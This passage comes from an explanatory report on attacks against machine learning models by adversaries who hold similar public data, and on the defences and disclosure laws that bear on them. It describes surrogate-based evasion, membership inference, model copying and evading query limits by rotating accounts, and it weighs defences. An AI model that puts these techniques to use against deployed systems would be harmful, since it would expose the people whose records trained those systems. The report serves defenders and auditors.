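| Code repositories still offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |
| Uses found in a sample of papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |

The sample contained about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or its derivatives, so the total number of uses was probably about five times as high. Researchers used DukeMTMC more than MS-Celeb-1M in 2020, even though Peng and colleagues could not find a copy of the original DukeMTMC. Researchers mostly used derivatives, which other people made by cropping, cleaning or relabelling the images. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data and were published after its withdrawal in an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are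 being widely used despite being taken down*.

The creators had not clearly told people to stop using the datasets. Microsoft said it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking research ethics guidelines, but not through an official channel. The licence for MS-Celeb-1M, which disappeared along with the dataset's website, had allowed only non-commercial research. Yet Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories, 18 of which had released models under licences that permitted commercial use.

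The withdrawals may have reduced use of the datasets, since these figures don't show how many people would have used them otherwise. But the figures come from published papers, whose authors have reputations to protect. An attacker working in secret has less reason to respect a withdrawal and may already have a copy. NIH had the same problem in 2008, since anyone who had downloaded the averages before 25 August could keep them.

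Withdrawing a dataset also makes auditing harder. If a company's face recognition model was trained on MS-Celeb-1M, outside auditors may need the photographs to find out which people the model recognises badly. Peng and colleagues recommend that creators keep the licence and documentation available after withdrawing a dataset, explain why they withdrew it, and try to display a withdrawal notice wherever copies and derivatives remain.

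### Publishing features or disarmed files

Publishers of malware datasets have an additional problem, because someone could run the files. The table shows what two of them released.

| | SOREL-20M (2020) | EMBER2024 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Files covered | Nearly 20 million | 3.2 million |
| Features, labels and hashes | Yes | Yes |
| Malicious files | 9.9 million, disarmed | No, but code to download them from VirusTotal |
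| Harmless files | No | No, but code to download them from VirusTotal |
| Trained models | 10 | 14 |

VirusTotal is a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. Downloading from it in this way requires an access key.

Sophos disarmed the malware in its dataset by changing two fields in each file's header. Its researchers argued that making the files run again would take knowledge, skill and time. They added that the malware had been circulating for some time, that antivirus products would recognise most of it, and that the servers it was built to contact had probably been shut down.

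These are good reasons to expect few infections from the release, but it is no less useful for training a surrogate. An attacker can train a detector on malware without running it, and the released features, labels and trained models save them work. Since most of each disarmed file is unchanged, the attacker can also calculate new features from the files.

Publishing only features hinders attackers more. Harang and Rudd (2020), in *SOREL-20M*, point out that the original EMBER dataset, which contained no files, made it difficult to study better features or create realistic evasive malware. An attacker has the same problem. A surrogate may show that lowering the value of one feature would make a file look harmless, but not how to change the program without breaking it. The target may also use features that the publisher didn't calculate.

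The hashes weaken this protection, because people with access to a malware archive can use them to find the original files, as the *RS-Del* researchers did. But Sophos published the hashes partly so that antivirus companies could recognise the malware, and without them researchers couldn't check that they had the right files.

Neither dataset includes the harmless files themselves. Harang and Rudd cite possible intellectual property problems, and Joyce and colleagues say they cannot legally share them. Leaving these files out incidentally withholds the ones attackers find hardest to collect, although both datasets include features calculated from them. It also makes research harder, because someone who invents a new feature can test it on SOREL-20M's malware but needs another source of harmless programs to measure false alarms.

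### Releasing synthetic data

A university could instead fit a generator to its survey and publish artificial records. This removes the direct link between a published row and a participant, but Guépin and colleagues' attack could still detect some participants with unusual records. It worked almost as well without access to the generator, so keeping the generator private helped only a little.

Differential privacy gives participants a stronger guarantee, because it limits how much any one person's record can affect the published data. The publisher enforces this limit by adding random noise, which usually makes the data less accurate, especially for small groups. If only 20 people in a survey have a rare disease, the noise may hide the pattern that a researcher wants to study.

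Neither version is designed to protect the clinic's patients or the owners of similar models. Their records aren't in the survey, so limiting the influence of each survey record doesn't protect them. If the artificial records preserve the relationship between weight and blood pressure well enough to train a useful medical model, an attacker may also be able to use them to train a shadow model or query the clinic's model. Synthetic data can increase the risk to these groups if the university would otherwise have published nothing.

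### What defenders, auditors and replicators gain

A publisher who restricts data to stop attackers also restricts the people who study attacks and build defences. Before the EMBER dataset was released, most researchers tested malware detectors on private collections, so nobody could tell whether one detector was better than another or had been tested on easier files. Joyce and colleagues report that the first EMBER dataset has been cited over 600 times. With help from a language model, they sorted a sample of the citing publications by topic and classed 36.2% as defensive security research and 18.1% as offensive. The rest were surveys, other datasets and work on machine learning methods. Defenders can also read the offensive papers. The count can't include any criminals who used the data without writing about it.

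Open data can reveal a weakness in malware detectors. The EMBER2024 dataset includes 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first. Joyce and colleagues' detector ranked an ordinary malicious file above a harmless one 99.7% of the time, but only 95.4% of the time when the malicious file was one of these, so its ranking errors were about 15 times as common on the evasive files. An attacker could study the same files to learn what once worked, though several antivirus products detected each of them by the time the dataset came out.

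Open data also benefits auditors and replicators. For example, the Pile's creators published both its training data and a random test portion, which made it easier to expose the misleading membership tests on language models. Openness also helps people who would struggle to pass an access review. Teachers use the EMBER data at institutions from high schools to graduate schools.

### Questions to answer before release

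*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposes a standard set of questions for dataset creators and warns that they generally can't foresee every misuse. They can still investigate the most likely ones.

- Whose private data does the release resemble? For the health survey, the university could list the clinics, insurers and employers that hold similar records, and the models they are likely to train. It could ask some of them what an attack would reveal.

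- Can someone use public data to identify a participant? The university can try the attacks itself with the best reference data available. It should test unusual people and relatives separately, since a low average risk can hide a few people who are easy to find. It should do this for summary statistics and synthetic records too.

- How much does the release improve an attack on someone else's model? The university can train a stand-in for the clinic's model on records it has kept back, then attack it twice, once with existing public data and once with the survey added. If the attack finds 2% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% both times, the survey adds little to that attack. If the figure rises to 8%, the university has a reason to restrict access. A better attack might produce a larger difference, so a small one is not proof of safety.

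- What do the intended users need? Doctors checking how common a variant is can use averages, while researchers developing new malware features need files. The publisher may be able to leave out the most sensitive records or offer them separately through a review.

- Do the terms cover models and derivatives? Peng and colleagues found that licences often leave this unclear. The publisher should also decide who will answer requests, watch for misuse and keep the documentation online after the original team has moved on.

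- What happens if the answers turn out to be wrong? A publisher who starts with gated access can open the dataset later, as NIH did with its averages. One who starts with an open download can stop distributing it, but can't recall the copies.

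## What can a model owner do when similar data is already public?

Model owners can decide how much to reveal about their own data, and they can build models that resist attackers who have similar data. They can't withdraw data that others have published. An email provider can keep its users' messages private but can't remove public spam archives from the internet, and an addiction clinic can't recall a health survey that a university has published.

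### Keeping the data secret

MITRE advises organisations to limit the public release of data, algorithms and models that are used in production or representative of those that are, reasoning that this makes it harder to target models trained on the same or similar data. It also suggests limiting the release of researchers' names and department structures if outsiders could use them to work out which datasets a team uses.

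An owner can only withhold data that other people don't already have. If the provider trained its spam filter on a public archive, it can hide only which archive it used, and a spammer might guess which one.

How much an owner gains by keeping training data secret also depends on the attack. When Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, knowing the training data and the algorithm lowered its median score by only about five points more than attacking without that knowledge. When Golbari and colleagues attacked image classifiers with LiRA, using mismatched data roughly halved the share of training-set members they identified. Orekondy and colleagues copied a bird classifier almost as well with unrelated photographs as with its own training images.

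Hiding which features a classifier uses, such as a sending server's reputation, may protect it more than hiding its training data. MITRE suggests running models in the cloud and computing the features there too. In Kaspersky's test, this would have stopped the attacker from learning the features by taking apart a customer's software. However, customers would have had to upload whole files.

### Does it help to hide the defence?

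In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured what an owner loses by revealing whether a model is defended against altered inputs. They treated evasion as a game in which the owner deploys either an ordinary or a defended model, and the attacker prepares images on either an ordinary or a defended surrogate.

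The study tested nine attacks on 181 image classifiers. Most of the classifiers came from public collections. The table shows how often the targets misclassified ImageNet pictures under one of the attacks.

| | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

The attack works better when the attacker's surrogate is the same type of model as the owner's. If the owner announces a defended model, the attacker uses a defended surrogate, and the target misclassifies 36.41% of the pictures. An owner who keeps the choice secret can pick at random, deploying an ordinary model 21.53% of the time and a defended one otherwise. The attacker then can't raise the expected error rate above 36.07%, whichever surrogate they use.

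Secrecy therefore saved the owner 0.34 percentage points in this example. It helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, secrecy saved 0.18 points on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10.

These gains are small, and the owner gets them only by sometimes deploying a model with no defence. If the owner always defends the model and the attacker expects this, disclosing the defence does no harm. Secrecy helps more when the attacker guesses wrong. An attacker who used an ordinary surrogate against the defended target in the table would lose 6.4 points.

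The study doesn't measure the value of hiding training data. All its models were trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and Fenaux and colleagues assume that attackers can get the training data, since it usually comes from public sources. To measure the effect of secrecy, a similar experiment would have to give the attacker the victim's dataset in some tests and a substitute in others, as Alecci and colleagues did.

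### Laws that require disclosure

The law may prevent some owners from keeping their data sources entirely secret. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. This applies to open-source models too. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum level of detail, which varies by data source.

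| Source of the data | What the developer must publish | How it could help an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | A name and, where available, a link | They can download the same data |
| Other public datasets | A general description | They may be able to guess which ones |
| Commercially licensed data | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images or something else | Very little |
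| Other private datasets | Names only if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Usually very little |
| Scraped web pages | The crawlers, dates and types of content, and the largest 10% of domains | They can scrape the same sites |
| Users' data | Whether the developer used it, and from which services | Very little |
| Output of other AI models | The names of any models on the market | They can query the same models |

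A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type that the developer used. Developers must list the 10% of domains that supplied the most content, but smaller companies need to list only 5% of domains or 1,000, whichever is fewer.

The law requires the Commission to take account of trade secrets, so developers don't have to give the exact mix of sources or list individual works in the template. They report even the total size only as one of three ranges, and the middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

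California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, when the developer collected the data, and whether the datasets include personal information or copyrighted material. The law has no express exception for trade secrets, but developers have some room to withhold details because the summary only has to be high-level.

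The EU duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office has sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not joined informal talks. It dates the first requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Such requests come before any formal proceedings.

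### The arguments over disclosure

Rights holders want to know whether developers used their work and respected their refusals. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) add that privacy watchdogs need this information to check for sensitive data, and researchers need it to understand what language models learn from. They reviewed five early training data summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and gave four a passing grade. They argue that large companies can produce adequate summaries if small teams can.

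Developers officially object to disclosing their training data because it is technically complex and tracing every source is difficult, according to Génération-NT's *Les géants de l'IA défient l'Europe en cachant leurs données d'entraînement*. The French news site suggests that they also fear lawsuits from copyright holders. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reports that the disclosure template left it unclear whether developers should work out the top 10% of domains separately for each type of data, such as text or images, or for all data together. He warns that vague wording could encourage companies to disclose less.

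Attackers barely come up in these arguments, but developers could reasonably raise the concern, because an attacker could use the same list of sources that a publisher checks for its own website to find the other sources.

### Are the summaries detailed enough to help an attacker?

A summary that follows the template would help an attacker who wants to build a surrogate for a language model. The two students who rebuilt GPT-2's training data knew that its pages came from links on Reddit. A summary would give an attacker today the names of large public datasets, the main websites and the dates of collection. The attacker would still have to guess how the developer filtered the pages and in what proportions it mixed the sources.

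A summary is much less useful for membership inference. A newspaper's domain on the list doesn't prove that the developer used a particular article. An attacker can use the latest collection date to find text that the model can't have learned from, but newer text also differs in its subjects and vocabulary, which made test sets such as WikiMIA unreliable.

Many summaries contain less than they could. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, lists 80 summaries, along with 46 models that appear to need one but for which it found none. It has graded 64 of the summaries for transparency and usefulness. The best came from small open developers such as Pleias, which received A+ for both. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 received C and D+. AIAL graded how well the summaries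 serve the public, but vague descriptions are also unhelpful to attackers.

The training data summaries give the least detail about data that only the developer has, so an attacker mainly learns from them which public data to collect. The attacker may be able to find that out without them. Nasr and colleagues compared ChatGPT's output with several public collections and inferred which one its training data most resembled.

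Developers could give people with a legitimate interest more detail about their training data without publishing it. The European Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular website. An attacker could pose as a rights holder, but would have to ask about one site at a time.

Neither law requires the owners of the spam filter or the clinic's blood pressure model to disclose their training data, because these models aren't general-purpose or generative.

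### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects a record even if the attacker has excellent auxiliary data. Suppose the clinic could train its model with the job applicant's record or without it. Training involves chance, so either choice could produce many different models. The training method has (*ε*, *δ*)-differential privacy if, for any set *S* of possible models,

P(model in *S*, with the record) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(model in *S*, without it) + *δ*,

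and the same is true with the two cases swapped. This must hold for every possible record and whatever the other records are.

Now let *S* be all the models that would lead the employer to label the applicant a patient. If the applicant's record is in the training data, the probability of getting one of these models is the attack's true positive rate. If it isn't, the probability is the false positive rate. The definition therefore gives

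TPR ≤ *e*^*ε* × FPR + *δ*.

The table shows the highest possible TPR for two false positive rates when *δ* is small enough to ignore.

| *ε* | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.0027% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.020% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 0.15% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 3.0% |

For *ε* = 8 and an FPR of 0.1%, the formula gives a limit of 298%, which rules nothing out. Swapping the two cases lowers the limit only to 99.97%. At the stricter FPR, *ε* = 8 still gives some protection, but *δ* matters more. A common choice of *δ* = 0.00001 adds 0.001 percentage points to every limit, which is more than a third of the limit for *ε* = 1 in the last column.

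The limit holds even if the employer has all the clinic's other records, thousands of shadow models and the target's weights. But it applies to one record at a time. If the clinic has three records for the same patient, the effective *ε* triples, so at an FPR of 0.1%, a guarantee of *ε* = 1 allows a TPR of about 2.0% instead of 0.27%.

Developers usually enforce the guarantee during training by limiting how far each example can move the model's weights at each step, then adding random noise. A smaller *ε* requires more noise, which normally makes the model less accurate.

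Differential privacy lowers accuracy substantially when a model learns only from the private data. In 2022, a team at DeepMind trained a CIFAR-10 classifier from scratch with *ε* = 8 and reached 81.4% accuracy, a record at the time. The ordinary CIFAR-10 models that Fenaux and colleagues tested averaged 94.0%. Language models also perform worse with differential privacy. Google's VaultGemma, released in 2025 with *ε* = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, performed about as well as ordinary models from some five years earlier.

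An owner can reduce the loss of accuracy by training on other data first. The DeepMind team started from a network pre-trained on a separate image collection and reached 83.8% accuracy on ImageNet with *ε* = 0.5. The clinic could pre-train its model on a public health survey, so that the model has less to learn from patients' data. The survey that helps the employer would then also help the clinic protect its patients, although the privacy guarantee wouldn't cover the people in the survey.

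Differential privacy doesn't prevent evasion or copying, because those attacks don't depend on any one record. It also doesn't reliably stop model inversion, as Zhang and colleagues' attack on digit classifiers showed.

### Limiting the answers

MITRE recommends returning only what an application needs. An owner can show fewer results, use broader classes, add random variation or round the scores.

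Rounding the model's scores would help the clinic. In the earlier example, models trained with the applicant's record typically gave it a score of about 0.993, and models trained without it gave about 0.953. Rounded to two decimal places, these become 0.99 and 0.95, which the employer can still tell apart. Rounded to one decimal place, both become 1.0, and a single query reveals nothing about membership. The doctors who use the model also lose the difference between these scores, but they may not need it.

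Removing the scores makes the attack harder but not impossible. Models tend to place their training examples further from the boundary between two answers than other examples. The employer could change the applicant's weight and other measurements little by little until the model's answer changes, then use the size of the change needed as a substitute for the score. This takes more queries and gives a rougher signal.

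Some services reveal this distance to the attacker. *Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) studies counterfactual explanations, which show a user a small change that would have altered the model's answer. For the clinic's model, an explanation might be that the prediction would have been normal blood pressure if the patient weighed five kilos less. The employer could then estimate the distance from one query.

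Ezzeddine and colleagues propose training the model with differential privacy and on fewer records. In their setup, the program that produces the explanations also learns from the training data, so if an owner applies differential privacy only to the model, the guarantee does not cover the explanations. Training on fewer records reduces the number of people who can be exposed, but their method keeps the records for which the model's predictions are least certain, and those may be the easiest to detect.

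Limiting the detail in a model's answers is a weak defence against copying, since Orekondy and colleagues' copy kept most of its accuracy when the target returned only the most likely class. Owners should also check whether scores appear anywhere outside the official answer, as Proofpoint's did in email headers.

### Limiting the queries

Suppose an owner allows each account 1,000 queries a day. The table shows how long one account would need for several attacks described earlier.

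| Attack | Queries | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion with an offline surrogate | None before the final input | None |
| Offline LiRA on one record | Up to 18 | Less than a day |
| RMIA | A few hundred | Less than a day |
| Copying with public photographs | 60,000 | 60 days |
| Building 30,000 records from the target's answers | 4.7 million | About 13 years |
| Copying a CIFAR-10 model without real data | 20 million | About 55 years |

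Query limits work best against attackers who have no similar data, because those attackers have to get their information by querying the target model. MITRE warns that query limits may not protect against attacks that need few queries or that run on an offline model.

Attackers can also open more accounts. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, sixty accounts could send the 60,000 photographs in a day. The campaigns that Anthropic alleges averaged under 700 exchanges per account, so the average account could have sent all of its exchanges in one day without reaching that limit. MITRE recommends combining short-term limits with longer-term quotas and watching for people who rotate accounts or spread their requests across many.

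The content of queries can also reveal an attacker. If a bird classifier suddenly receives thousands of pictures of sofas and cars, its owner has reason to investigate. The owner could also check whether incoming files match well-known public datasets, though an attacker can avoid an exact match by changing each file slightly.

### Adversarial training

An owner who expects offline attacks has to make the model itself harder to fool. The table shows the results of Fenaux and colleagues' strongest attack in each case. The defended models used adversarial training and other published defences.

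| Share of images misclassified | CIFAR-10: ordinary | CIFAR-10: defended | ImageNet: ordinary | ImageNet: defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.0% | 12.3% | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| Ordinary surrogate | 98.4% | 16.9% | 71.1% | 32.0% |
| Defended surrogate | 95.5% | 29.5% | 56.2% | 36.5% |

The defended models made more mistakes on ordinary images but far fewer under attack. The two groups didn't have the same mix of model designs, which may explain part of the difference on ordinary images.

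An owner could still overestimate the protection by testing with the wrong surrogate. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from an ordinary surrogate added 4.6 points to the defended models' error rate, while the best from a defended surrogate added 17.2. Attackers don't have to train a defended surrogate, since researchers have published many. Fenaux and colleagues found no clear link between a defended model's own robustness and how well its attacks transferred, so a more robust model isn't necessarily a better surrogate.

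Awad and colleagues found the defence much less effective. When the surrogate and the target were both adversarially trained convolutional networks, the target classified only 9% of images correctly. But they allowed changes of up to 16 steps in each colour value, compared with 8 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet in the other study. They also used a form of adversarial training that takes less compute. A defence that works well against small changes can fail against larger ones, so owners need to decide how much an attacker could change an input without spoiling it.

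MITRE also suggests combining several different models, so that an input that fools one doesn't decide the result. The models have to be different enough that the same input is unlikely to fool most of them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that images prepared against one purifier usually got past others too.

### Adding private data

An owner can also train on data that isn't in any public collection. The provider's thousands of invoices, for example, may let its filter catch a scam that gets past the spammer's surrogate.

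It is uncertain how much training on private data helps in general. In Kaspersky's test, attacks using surrogates trained on separate files worked about as well as attacks with full access to the network. Having different files is therefore not enough, and the target has to learn something from the private data that a surrogate can't learn from the attacker's data. For example, an owner who adds more of the same kind of spam may improve a spam filter without making it any less like the surrogate.

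Adding training data can also create a new privacy problem, because text used to fine-tune a language model is often easier to detect than the text the model was first trained on. An owner who adds personal records to make evasion harder may therefore need differential privacy.

### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Evasion with a surrogate | Copying | Membership inference | Reconstructing faces from a stolen model |
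|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping data secret | Helps if substitutes are poor | Little effect if broad public data works | Can weaken attacks that need matching data | Helps if public faces look different |
| Limiting answers | No effect on offline work | Makes the copy less accurate | Weakens attacks that use scores | No effect |
| Limiting queries | No effect on offline work | Adds time and cost | Stops only attacks that need many queries | No effect |
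| Adversarial training | Reduces success, less so against defended surrogates | Not designed for it | Not designed for it | Not designed for it |
| Differential privacy | Not designed for it | Not designed for it | Sets a firm limit if *ε* is small | Doesn't hide a person's general likeness if it protects single photographs |
| Adding private data | Helps if it teaches the target something new | Uncertain | Puts the added records at risk | Uncertain |

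The last column assumes that the attacker already has the weights, so the first priority there is to prevent the theft. MITRE recommends encrypting models and restricting access to them within the organisation. For poisoning, it recommends checking file hashes, recording where each dataset came from and removing suspicious examples before training.

### Testing the model as an attacker would

MITRE advises owners to test their models for data leakage, hidden triggers and vulnerability to attack. Unlike an attacker, the owner knows which records were in the training data.

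The clinic should set aside a random sample of its records before training, instead of relying on later patients' records. It should then ask someone who hasn't seen the training data to collect public data, using only what an outsider could find out. That person trains shadow models on the public data and attacks the clinic's model.

The clinic should run the same attack with shadow models trained on its own held-out records. Suppose that, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identifies 1% of members when it uses public data and 6% when it uses the clinic's data. Much of the clinic's current protection then depends on outsiders not having data as good as its own, and a new public dataset could remove that protection. If both figures are 6%, the clinic gains nothing by keeping quiet about its data and needs a different defence.

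A small clinic will struggle to measure a false positive rate as low as 0.1%, because with 500 held-out records it would expect only half a false positive. It can get more from the same records by training 100 models, each on a random half of 1,000 records, which gives 50,000 tests on non-members. The tests aren't independent, so the result is less precise than it would be with 50,000 independent tests. The clinic should also look at the most exposed patients separately.

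A provider testing its spam filter should alter messages using several surrogates, including adversarially trained ones, and send them through the complete system. It should also try random changes of the same size. If those work just as well, the filter is fragile, but the attack's success doesn't depend on the surrogate or the public data. To test how easily the filter can be copied, the provider can train a copy on public emails within a realistic query budget and measure how often the copy agrees with the filter.

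The results can also expose a faulty claim of differential privacy. Rearranging the earlier limit gives

*ε* ≥ log((TPR − *δ*) / FPR).

LiRA identified 8.4% of the training examples of an ordinary CIFAR-10 model at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Ignoring *δ* and sampling error, this means the training method's *ε* was at least about 4.4. If an owner claims *ε* = 1 and a large test gives the same result, the training code or the privacy calculation contains a mistake. A weak attack's failure to identify training examples proves much less, because a stronger attack might identify more.
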